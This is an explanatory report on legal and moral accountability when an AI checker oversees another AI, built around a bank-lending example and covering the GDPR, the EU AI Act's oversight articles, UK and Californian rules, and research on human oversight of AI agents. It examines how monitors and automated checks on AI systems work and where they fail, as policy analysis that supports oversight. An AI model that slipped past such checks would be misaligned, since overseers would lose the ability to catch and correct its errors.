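# Accountability when AI systems oversee other AI systems

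## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for checking an AI?

Banks, employers, hospitals and software companies use AI systems for work that their staff used to do, such as deciding on loans, sorting job applications, reading scans and writing code. The systems make mistakes, so someone has to check their work. One person can check a few dozen decisions a day but not thousands, so companies increasingly use a second AI system to do the checking. It lets most of the first system's work through and blocks the rest or hands it to a person. This report calls the first system the working AI and the second the AI checker.

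The pressure to do this is greatest with AI agents, which plan and carry out a task over many steps instead of producing one answer. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader whose agent handles dozens of items of her correspondence an hour. If she approves every reply, she is back to handling her own correspondence. If she only looks over the general pattern occasionally, she learns that the agent has disclosed something confidential after the message has been sent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human approval of each action in a long task "impossible by construction".

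Much of the law still assumes that a human checks an AI system's decisions. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires natural persons (human beings, not companies) to oversee high-risk systems. When a machine does the checking and lets a harmful decision through, who has to explain it, and to whom?

### A bank with two AI systems

Suppose a bank's working AI decides 10,000 loan applications a day and gets 200 wrong, either by refusing people who meet the bank's lending rules or by lending to people who don't. An AI checker then reviews every decision. It lets through 10% of the wrong decisions (its miss rate), so it catches 180 and misses 20. It also stops 1% of the right decisions (its false-alarm rate), or 98 of the other 9,800. Everything it stops goes to a human reviewer, which is called escalation.

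The reviewers therefore see 278 cases a day, about a third of which contain no error. At five minutes a file, that is some 23 hours of work, enough for three people. Reading all 10,000 would take more than 800 hours and about a hundred people, and the whole commercial argument for the checker is that it avoids this work. But no person looks at the other 9,722 decisions before they leave the bank, and 20 of them contain errors the checker missed. A reviewer who sampled these files at random would read nearly 500 for each error she found.

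Six parties are involved in those 20 decisions. The bank is the deployer under the AI Act, which means it uses an AI system under its own authority. One outside company is the provider of the working AI, which means it developed the system and put it on the market. Another company made the checker. The other three are the reviewers, the applicant who got the wrong answer, and the regulator that supervises the bank.

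### Actor and forum

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In political speech, "accountability" can mean almost anything good, and Bovens compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His definition is much narrower, and AI researchers have since adopted it.

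Bovens, a professor of public administration, was writing about the institutions of the European Union, and the forums he had in mind were parliaments, courts, audit offices, superiors and journalists. His scheme also fits the bank fairly well. Suppose the regulator takes up the case of an applicant whom the working AI wrongly refused. The bank must first tell the regulator what the two systems did with the file and what tests it ran on the checker before relying on it. The regulator then asks why the bank settled for a checker that misses one error in ten. Finally, the regulator judges the answers and may order changes or impose a fine.

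Scholars have disagreed about whether accountability requires possible consequences for the actor. Some would count reporting, justifying and debating as enough. Bovens sided with those who require that consequences be possible, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity, and they need not come from the forum itself. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anyone and still get people redress. Under this definition, a bank that posts its checker's accuracy figures on its website has been transparent, which helps, but it has not yet accounted to anybody, because no particular body has to read the figures and no reader can demand a better explanation.

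Bovens also separated accountability from control, a distinction that people lose most easily with AI checkers. Control covers every means of directing conduct, including orders, incentives and rules set beforehand. Accountability is the form of control that works through explanation to a forum, mostly after the fact. An AI checker is plainly a control, since it can stop 180 wrong decisions a day without anyone explaining anything. So adding a checker does not by itself make a bank more accountable. It changes what the bank has to explain, from why its system refused a particular person to why it trusted a second system to notice.

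Two later formulations add points that matter for the bank. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications), all of which must be present for the relation to exist. The standards are easy to forget, but a regulator that has never settled what miss rate is too high has no basis for judging the bank's answers. The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)*, part of a set of AI principles from an intergovernmental economic organisation, expects whoever develops or operates an AI system to ensure that it functions properly and to demonstrate this, for instance through documentation or audits. This is wider than Bovens's definition because it covers the duty to get things right as well as the duty to explain them.

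### Cause, responsibility, liability

People confuse accountability with three related ideas, partly because of language. Bovens points out that French, German, Dutch and Spanish have no exact equivalent of the English word and do not distinguish it from "responsibility".

Causing something is the weakest of the three. Antony Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), imagines a guest who breaks a valuable vase because a running child knocks him into it. The guest is part of the cause but is not to blame. His host will still expect him to say what happened, though no one would expect that of a gust of wind. The working AI caused the applicant to be refused as wind might cause a vase to break, so identifying the AI as the cause does not yet identify anyone who owes the applicant an explanation.

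Responsibility often means the duties that come with a post. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many senses the word has, and *Hart on Responsibility* starts from that story. A captain is responsible for the ship from the moment of taking command, drunk or sober, even if nobody ever asks about the voyage. The captain is accountable only if somebody can ask. A reviewer at the bank is likewise responsible for her queue, but if no one ever looks at her decisions, she is accountable to no one for them.

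Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to pay a penalty. Duff uses the word for being open to blame or conviction, and gives the example of a driver who hits a neighbour's parked car. The driver owes the neighbour an explanation in any case, but he is to blame if he swerved to avoid a snail and not if he swerved to avoid a small boy. Someone can also be liable without having to answer for what happened. Under strict liability, the makers of some products must pay for harm even if nobody shows that they were at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* reports the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's advice to keep accountability distinct from liability to compensate. In the bank example, an insurer could pay all 20 applicants every evening without anyone ever finding out why the checker missed them.

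Duff's most useful example here is a shopkeeper. Under Britain's Food Safety Act 1990, the prosecution needs to prove only that the shop sold unsafe food, and the shopkeeper is acquitted if she proves that she took all reasonable precautions. Duff describes this as strict answerability without strict liability. Something like it seems right for a bank with an AI checker. The bank should have to say more than "the checker passed it", because it chose the checker, but it should be able to defend itself by showing that it chose and tested the checker carefully. Baum and colleagues reach a similar position on AI agents. In their view, the person who sets an agent's limits in advance must answer for what it does regardless of fault, because that person had the earlier chance to take precautions. This is less harsh than it may sound because, as Duff's example of the driver shows, having to answer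 for something doesn't mean taking the blame for it.

### What an overseer needs

Oversight here means supervision of a working system by someone who can affect what it does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four activities: monitoring the system, assessing the risk, deciding whether to act, and intervening. The paper measures the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the frequency and severity of harm, so having someone in the post does not count by itself.

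*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions a person must meet to oversee an AI system successfully. She needs the power to change the outcome. She needs to know enough about the situation to see that something is wrong and what would fix it. She needs self-control, which includes the ability to keep her attention on the work. If the job is so dull that anyone's attention would wander, she fails this condition through no fault of her own. Finally, she has to want to prevent the harm. The paper also warns about "pseudo-options", which only appear to give the overseer power over the system, such as a stop button that does not work or an office where everyone ignores what she says.

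The paper argues that the first three conditions are also what it takes to be morally responsible for an outcome. If the bank's software lets a reviewer click "overturn" and then sends the refusal anyway, the bank has no oversight and cannot fairly blame the reviewer. People in that position seem to sense this. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt they knew less and saw a weaker link between themselves and a drone crash than participants who did have a choice.

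A "human in the loop" takes part in every decision, while a "human on the loop" watches and can intervene. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the two by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision is made, whereas with a human on the loop, the decision goes ahead. A system that waits for approval therefore has a human in the loop, and one that allows thirty seconds for a veto has a human on the loop, even though the two may look almost the same on a screen.

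Writers disagree about what counts as oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) treats the human in the loop as a common form of oversight, with roots in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. Baum and Laux reserve "oversight" for the switch. They argue that someone whose click the process needs in order to run is a component of it. The same person may also oversee the process, but in their view that is a separate role, and the two can conflict. The terminology matters less than the observation behind it, that a compulsory click on "approve" shows a person was present but not whether she judged the case.

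At the bank, the reviewers are in the loop for the 278 escalated cases, assuming that no letter goes out until one of them has signed it off. They are neither in the loop nor on it for the other 9,722, since they never see those files. The bank could put an employee on the loop by providing a live view of the decisions and the power to halt them. It could also have someone read a sample of the logs every Friday, which would improve next week's decisions but do nothing about letters already sent. Somebody also chose how suspicious the checker should be, which fits a third position, over the loop, that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes for people who set objectives and review overall performance. The paper also identifies a weakness in each arrangement. Approving every decision is the strongest control but the slowest, and reviewers start rubber-stamping when there are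 too many decisions. Watching for exceptions depends on vigilance, which fades. Oversight from over the loop can handle any volume but detects harm to an individual late.

### Who could answer for the 20

When the regulator asks about one of the 20 missed errors, every party may have a decent reply. The maker of the working AI never promised perfection. The checker's maker promised a 10% miss rate and delivered it. The reviewers never saw the file, and the bank bought the best products it could find. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot tell whom to call. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, who name credit scoring among the sensitive uses of AI, see two ways for it to end badly. Accountability can spread over so many actors that none of them answers, or it can land on an actor that cannot bear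 it, and the AI itself is an obvious candidate for that. (Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, observes that in too many cases people cannot question today's AI, let alone sanction it.)

To deal with the problem of many hands, a forum can hold the organisation to account as a single actor, go to the person at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by what he or she contributed. Bovens thinks the last option is the fairest to individuals, but legal forums often choose the first because it spares them from working out who did what inside the organisation. The first option also looks like the natural place to begin with the bank. The regulator holds the bank to account, and the bank can in turn act as a forum for its two suppliers if its contracts let it question them and threaten them with a penalty.

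Whether one AI can accountably oversee another is therefore really three questions, and a good answer to one does not supply the others.

It is hard to judge whether the checker can do the job from its 10% miss rate alone. We also need to know how many of the 200 errors human readers would have caught, and which 20 the checker misses. It matters whether those 20 are scattered or are all refusals of the same kind of applicant.

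The example assumes that the working AI made 200 errors, but a real bank would not know the total. It would see only what its checker stopped, which on this day was 180 errors that the reviewers confirmed and 98 false alarms. If the working AI had made 280 errors and the checker had missed 100 of them, the reviewers' records would be the same. The bank therefore can't use those records alone to prove what share of errors its checker catches.

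We can decide who is accountable when the checker fails without first answering the other two questions. A bank with a poor checker and no test results can still be fully accountable for the 20 applicants, as long as a regulator can demand an explanation, find it inadequate and act on that finding.

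## Which laws require a human overseer, and what must that person do?

A regulator that questions the bank about its 20 missed errors needs a standard to judge the answers by. Several laws supply part of that standard by requiring human involvement, but they differ in what the person must do. Depending on the law, she may have to take part in the decision, only be able to step in, review a case when the person affected complains, or supervise the software that handles complaints. The bank's three reviewers could therefore be enough to meet one of these duties but not another.

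### A person must take part in the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example, so the rule clearly covers the bank's refusals. It also covers software that isn't AI, such as a simple points system that turns people down.

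The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that Article 22 is a prohibition with exceptions, although it is phrased as a right, so a bank cannot simply automate until somebody objects. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had led a lender to refuse a woman a loan. The agency argued that it only produced a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would lack protection, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would not count as having decided anything. A bank's refusal therefore still falls under Article 22 if the person who signs it just follows the machine.

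Nobody at the bank signs 9,722 of the day's decisions. The automated checker reviews them, but on an ordinary reading, two automated systems in a row are still automated processing. So the bank needs one of the exceptions in Article 22(2), which apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it, or the applicant has given explicit consent.

Most lenders would rely on the contract exception. It is debatable whether automation is "necessary" for a loan, since banks lent money for centuries without it. In guidelines adopted in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities accepted that the number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, but said the exception doesn't apply if a less intrusive method would work as well. The bank could read all 10,000 files with about a hundred staff, so it would have to argue that this would cost too much,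 and it is unclear how a court would respond.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle the point in the lenders' favour. Its draft, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. The proposal has since lost support. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* lists amendments on pseudonymised data, sensitive data and AI training but none on automated decisions. In the European Parliament, a draft from June largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee text,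 according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament had yet to settle its position when White wrote on 22 October, and the final negotiations cannot start until it does, so the 2018 wording still applies.

California's SB 1120 is much stricter but covers a narrow field. Since January 2025, it has governed health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether they will pay for it. The software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do so, and must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and the circumstances of the case. An insurer cannot use a consent form to avoid this requirement.

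The ban covers denials, delays and changes, but appears to let software approve treatment on its own. Suppose a lending law likewise let software approve loans but not refuse them on its own, and 3,000 of the bank's 10,000 daily decisions were refusals. Loan officers would have to read all 3,000 files, which at five minutes each would take 250 hours a day and require about thirty people instead of three. Their review would help applicants whom the working AI wrongly refused, but it wouldn't catch loans to people who don't meet the bank's rules.

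### A person must be able to oversee and stop the system

The EU's AI Act takes a different approach to high-risk AI systems, a category that includes systems for judging whether people are creditworthy. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as it stood in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Nobody has to take part in any particular decision. Instead, the person to whom the deployer assigns oversight must be able to do five things:

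- understand what the system does well and badly, and monitor it closely enough to notice when something goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it;
- interpret the output correctly, with whatever tools are available for that;
- decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
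- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The provider has to enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much of each a loan reviewer needs is open to argument. Article 14 also requires the provider only to enable oversight. A provider could apparently comply by giving the overseer everything she needs to resist automation bias, even if she then approves every case without scrutiny. Sterz and colleagues give four conditions for successful oversight: power, knowledge, self-control and the will to prevent harm. Article 14's list covers the first two well, but it addresses self-control only in the line on automation bias and omits the will to prevent harm.

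The bank would have difficulty showing that its reviewers can override the system in any particular situation. They can do so in the 278 cases the checker escalates. For the other 9,722, the bank would have to rely on the word "reverse", since a second letter can undo a refusal, but someone would first have to find the case that needs reversing.

Article 14(5) goes further for remote biometric identification systems, such as stadium cameras that match faces to a list of banned supporters. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in those fields can lead to someone losing their liberty. The rule does not affect the bank's lending systems because they do not identify people by face.

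Article 14 mainly binds the company that makes the system. The bank's own duties are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The bank must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It can otherwise organise the work as it likes. It must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them.

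Deployers must monitor how the system operates, but a financial institution meets this requirement by complying with the internal governance rules it already has under financial services law. It must still assign overseers, so even a bank with an excellent risk committee needs to be able to name the people who can override its lending system.

These duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance weren't ready. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including credit systems, as the law firm Cooley explains. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The regulation also softened the general duty on companies to make sure their staff understand AI, but overseers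 of high-risk systems will still need the training that Article 26 requires.

Systems already in use may be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), also from a law firm, explains that a stand-alone system on the market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A bank that installs its working AI this winter and doesn't change the design might therefore never need an Article 14 overseer for it. I don't expect many lending systems to stay unchanged for long, though, because the economy and the applicants change. How long the exemption lasts will largely depend on whether regulators treat retraining on new data as a substantial modification.

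### How Article 22 and Article 14 differ

Baum and Laux argue that Article 22 and Article 14, often treated as versions of one idea, put the human in different places. Read literally, Article 22 calls for a human in the loop (a "gate", in their terms), while Article 14 calls for a human on the loop (a "switch") who has also prepared for the job.

At one bank, a clerk clicks "confirm" every three seconds and approves all 10,000 decisions in a little over eight hours. At another, nobody approves individual decisions, but two analysts watch the refusal rates, pull files that look odd and can halt the system. Under the literal wording of Article 22, only the first bank has a human in its decisions, but the second is plainly closer to what Article 14 requires. Baum and Laux conclude that well-run monitoring with the power to halt a system may protect people better than the case-by-case approval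 that Article 22 seems to demand.

Their contrast is based on the wording, and the difference is smaller in practice. The 2018 guidelines reject token involvement and require someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA judgment also supports this reading. The clerk would very probably not meet this standard.

But the two articles differ even if every reviewer is conscientious. Article 22 concerns one decision at a time, so someone who reads each file carefully may never notice that refusals of self-employed applicants doubled in March. An analyst under Article 14 could spot the doubling within days and still do nothing for a plumber whom the system wrongly refused in February.

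The two articles also create different kinds of accountability. Article 22 gives the applicant a right, which they can enforce against the bank through a data protection authority or a court, and whose protection they can give up by consenting. Article 14 sets a design requirement for the provider that applicants cannot waive. Cooley notes that national authorities remain mainly responsible for supervising AI in financial institutions, so the bank may answer to its financial supervisor about its overseers and to a privacy regulator about its refusals.

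For Baum and Laux, a person can intervene in time if she can act before the decision takes effect, however long that is. If the bank held its refusal letters overnight and an analyst went through the day's refusals before the letters were sent, she would count as intervening in time, even though she was reading them hours later. This would delay the letters by a day, which seems a smaller burden than needing a hundred readers.

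If one person has to be both gate and switch, Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent review the overall pattern. At the bank, that would be someone other than the three reviewers. Legislators have not separated the two roles as clearly as the taxonomy does. For example, the two-person rule for biometric matches is a gate, but it appears in the AI Act's article on oversight.

### A person must review the decision on request

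Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, a bank that uses the contract or consent exception to automate its lending must still give applicants at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A person must therefore review decisions when applicants request it, but need not take part in every decision.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, widens this right for borrowers. It covers any creditworthiness assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if that processing is not the sole basis for the decision. The bank therefore cannot avoid the right by having a person sign off on the decision. The applicant can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, state her view and have the bank review both the assessment and the decision.

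Review on request takes far less work than reading every file because most people don't ask for it. Of the 20 errors the checker missed, some were wrongful refusals and some were loans that the bank should not have made. People who receive a loan by mistake are unlikely to complain, and people who were wrongly refused may assume that the refusal was right. So this duty can correct individual wrongs that people notice, but the bank learns little from it about how many errors its checker misses.

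The United Kingdom's main rule is now human review on request. Its version of the GDPR used to contain the same Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, or DUAA, replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D for decisions from 5 February 2026, as Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. A British lender can now automate significant decisions on most lawful grounds, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. If such a decision involved no "meaningful human involvement", Article 22C requires the lender to inform the applicant and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, quotes the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describing the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards".

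On 31 March, the ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), its draft guidance on the new articles. According to Inside Privacy, the ICO does not count designing or building a system as human involvement in its decisions, because that work comes before any real case. On that view, the bank employee who set the checker's sensitivity has not taken part in refusing any applicant. The ICO also excludes from the new articles systems that only apply a rule a person has already set, such as accepting one type of payment card and declining another. A fixed limit in the bank's software might fall outside the articles for the same reason, but the working AI's judgement of an applicant would not.

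The guidance is not final. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO's timetable, *Technology*, schedules the final version for "Winter 2026". On 13 November, the ICO's report on AI in online advertising, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming.

California has a general rule as well as its medical one. Regulations from the state's privacy agency took effect on 1 January 2026, and businesses already using automated decision-making have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on it. These rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, including lending. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. Otherwise the business must tell people about the technology and let them opt out, though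 it can usually offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision instead. The rules will affect banks less than other businesses because the state's privacy law exempts personal data already covered by federal financial privacy law.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, combines several of these duties. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. A worker can ask the platform to review an automated decision, such as a refusal to pay, and must receive a reasoned written reply within two weeks. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. The platform also needs enough trained people to oversee its systems, with authority to override them, and it may not dismiss or discipline those people for using that authority. The AI Act gives overseers no such protection, so a reviewer at the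 bank whose manager punished her for overturning too many refusals would have to rely on ordinary employment law.

### Qualified staff must supervise automated handling

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to describing one machine checking another. If a social network's software removes a post, the author can complain through an internal system that the platform must keep open for at least six months after the decision. The platform can use a second AI to examine the complaint and recommend whether to restore the post. However, Article 20(6) requires it to decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff", and not by automated means alone. The rule has applied to platforms in general since February 2024, though small ones are exempt.

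How much a supervisor must do is less clear. Supervising could mean running the complaints department, checking its error rates and reviewing a sample of files. The ban on purely automated decisions suggests something closer to having a person involved in each case, and the Act's preamble supports this by mentioning human review where a platform uses automated means. On the looser reading, a platform could have a few trained people oversee an AI that settles thousands of complaints a day. On the stricter reading, a person would have to be involved in every complaint, but not in every removal, and removals usually far outnumber complaints.

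### Which duties bind the bank

Suppose the bank is in the EU and lends to consumers there. In December 2026 it can lawfully issue most of its decisions without a person seeing them if it can defend the contract exception or has obtained explicit consent, and if it has people ready to review refusals when applicants ask. From December 2027 it will also need named overseers for any lending system the AI Act covers.

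| What a person must do | Law | Does it bind the bank? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take part in the decision | GDPR, Article 22(1) | Yes, unless the contract, legal authorisation or consent exception applies | May 2018 |
| Decide medical denials | California SB 1120 | No, only health insurers | January 2025 |
| Be able to monitor, override and stop the system | AI Act, Article 14 | Indirectly; the duty falls on the provider of the working AI | 2 December 2027 |
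| Oversee with competence, training, authority and support | AI Act, Article 26(2) | Yes, as deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Confirm a biometric match with a second person | AI Act, Article 14(5) | No, only users of remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Review an automated decision on request | GDPR, Article 22(3) | Yes, if the bank relies on contract or consent | May 2018 |
| Explain and review a credit assessment on request | Consumer Credit Directive | Yes, for the consumer loans it covers | 20 November 2026 |
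| Intervene on request | UK GDPR, Article 22C | Only in any UK business | 5 February 2026 |
| Hear an appeal, where the business offers one instead of an opt-out | California privacy regulations | Only for Californian customers, and rarely for loan data | 1 January 2027 for existing uses |
| Review decisions about platform workers, and decide account closures | Platform Work Directive | No, only digital labour platforms | National laws due 2 December 2026 |
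| Supervise the handling of complaints | Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | No, only online platforms | February 2024 |

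## Can an AI checker satisfy a legal duty of human oversight?

From December 2027, the AI Act will require the bank to assign people to oversee its lending system. The AI checker already reviews every decision, which the bank's three human reviewers could never do, so the bank will want to know how much of the duty the checker can fulfil. The bank could argue that the checker replaces the human overseer, that it is a tool the overseer uses, or that people did the overseeing earlier, when they set the limits the checker enforces. The Act's wording rules out the first argument. The other two are stronger, but people would still have work to do under either.

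### Replacing the overseer

In the European Commission's text, Article 26(2) requires deployers to "assign human oversight to natural persons". Article 14 requires providers to enable natural persons to carry out that oversight. Neither the checker nor the company that sells it is a natural person, so the bank cannot assign the oversight to either of them.

Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, explain where the term "natural persons" came from, working from the provisional text of early 2024. The Commission's first draft let the "user" of a system carry out oversight measures, and a user could be a company. The draft also called overseers "individuals", which the German version translated as *Personen*, a word that can include companies. The negotiators settled on "natural persons" to make clear that overseers could not be companies,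 and this wording also excludes AI checkers.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provision does not change who must do the overseeing, though the bank might argue that its checker serves this aim better if it catches 180 of 200 errors and tired reviewers would catch fewer. Article 14(2) also stresses risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. This suggests using the checker to reduce the risk and people to deal with what remains, including the 20 errors the checker missed.

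Griesel and Matschak found no minimum number of overseers in the Act and no clear answer on whether a deployer can use another firm's staff. The bank needs at least one human overseer, and two contractors might be enough.

### A tool for the overseer

Under Article 14(3), oversight can rely on measures that the provider builds into the system, measures that it identifies for the deployer to put in place, or both. The paragraph does not rule out using an AI system as such a measure. Overseers must also be able to detect anomalies, and nobody could do that across 10,000 decisions a day without software to flag them.

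Two other articles encourage automated checks. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible and, where appropriate, to add controls for risks they cannot eliminate. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance, which could include a maximum miss rate. Article 15 allows providers to make a system robust through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. A checker that holds back a doubtful refusal until a person has reviewed it would fit both articles well.

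However, the provider must comply with Articles 9 and 15 as well as Article 14, so a checker that helps with risk management does not automatically count as human oversight. It has to help a person monitor, interpret, override or stop the system. If the checker passes 9,722 decisions and keeps no record of why, it has filtered out errors, but nobody can oversee those decisions any better than before. If it also shows two analysts how refusal rates are changing for each type of applicant, gives a reason for every flag, and lets them open any file or halt the letters, it becomes part of how they oversee the system.

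Who supplies the checker also matters. The provider identifies both kinds of measure in Article 14(3), but the bank bought its checker from a different company. If the instructions for the working AI don't mention a checker, that AI's provider can hardly count one among its own oversight measures. The bank can still use the checker, because Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own resources.

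Alternatively, the provider could integrate the checker into its lending system. Article 25(4), as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), would then require a written agreement between the provider and the checker's maker, giving the provider the information and technical access it needs. The bank would not be a party to that agreement, so it would still need its own contract to see the checker's test results.

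Some people think Article 14 requires automated checks on AI agents. In *Article 14 at runtime*, a discussion on a Commission forum, Sirkkavaara (2026) argues that every consequential action needs a recorded decision to allow it, block it or send it to a person. He promotes a tool that does this and accepts that the Act prescribes no particular technical design. Another participant, Remy Wehrung, objected that a checker nobody can inspect only moves the opacity from the AI to the checker itself. Sirkkavaara's answer was to publish the checker's code. This would help an auditor, but a reviewer with five minutes for a file needs to know why the checker flagged it.

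### Limits set in advance

People can also oversee a system by deciding beforehand what it may do. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight and describe it in detail for AI agents. The person in charge writes down the agent's purposes, the limits of its authority, what it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand over to a human. Machines enforce these instructions while the agent works. The person in charge then reads the records and revises the instructions for the next round.

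At the bank, the head of lending might forbid the working AI to use postcodes and tell it to treat irregular income as a reason to look further rather than to refuse. She might also have the checker escalate every application above €50,000 and halt refusals if the refusal rate for any group of applicants jumps by a fifth.

The idea that built-in operating limits can count as human oversight has some official support. Griesel and Matschak report that a 2020 Commission White Paper treated them as a form of it, giving the example of a limit that makes the system hand a decision to a person. Recital 73 of the Act's preamble says that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee built-in limits that the system cannot override. But Article 14 doesn't mention such limits. Its first paragraph refers to oversight while a system is in use, and a limit set months before a decision looks like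 preparation for that decision rather than oversight during use.

Baum and colleagues reply by treating writing the instructions, running the agent and inspecting the results as one repeating cycle that takes place while the system is in use. This works only if somebody keeps the cycle going. If the head of lending sets her limits in 2027 and never looks at them again, she has made a design decision and is not overseeing the agent.

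The paper also matches its approach to the abilities listed in Article 14(4). Reading the agent's records against the instructions corresponds to monitoring, and stating the instructions as reasons helps people interpret what the agent did. Revising the instructions, together with automatic tripwires and hand-offs, corresponds to overriding and stopping. The paper does not match anything to the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias. The match with overriding is loose, because Article 14(4)(d) concerns "any particular situation" and a revised rule helps only later applicants. A plumber who was wrongly refused benefits only if one of the automatic limits sends his file to a person.

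Baum and colleagues assume that the deployer should set the limits, and they think this task could fall under its duties in Article 26. The provider would still have to design a system that can follow such limits and show whether it did. The paper leaves two legal points open. Nobody yet knows whether writing the limits could count as a substantial modification of a high-risk system, which would make the deployer its provider under Article 25, with all of a provider's duties. It is also unclear how much responsibility a provider would carry if it shipped its system with default limits, which busy banks would probably leave unchanged.

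The paper assigns moral responsibility according to what failed. The bank is responsible for poor limits and unread records, and the provider is responsible for a system that could not take in the limits or did not obey them. Both can be fully responsible for the same harm because, in the paper's words, "Responsibility is not a pie". Whether either must pay compensation is a separate question.

The account does not yet fit the bank exactly, because it covers a single person in charge of AI agents. The paper says the account needs more work before it can extend to institutions or to agents that negotiate jointly. It also expresses doubt that current agents meet the account's conditions. If they don't, it says companies should postpone high-risk uses, but it leaves open whether going ahead would breach Article 14.

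### Can people follow and reverse what an agent does?

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the problem lies in Article 14 itself, because its list of abilities assumes that people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt or reverse its actions. Agents may work too fast for that, and some direct other agents. An automatic emergency stop requires someone to have foreseen the events that should trigger it. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, which may not exist once the agent has paid out money or sent a confidential file.

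A defender of the checker as a tool can point out that Article 14(4) requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not mention real time. The checker can also hold each action until its review is complete, so a person needs to follow only the exceptions. This reasonably answers the objection about speed, but it makes the overseer depend on the checker to detect what she cannot.

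Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, and it lost money. A later version, with improved models and better oversight tools, including a second AI acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. Anthropic changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the second AI, but it shows that a supervised system can work in one office and fail in another.

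Someone who defends limits set in advance can deal with irreversible actions by identifying them beforehand and requiring approval for them. The bank may never recover a loan it has paid out, but it can hold the payment for a day. Foreseeing what should trigger a stop is a harder problem, because the conditions for escalation have to be foreseen too. Baum and colleagues do not expect the instructions to be complete at the start and rely on each inspection to improve them, which protects future applicants more than those whose cases reveal the gaps.

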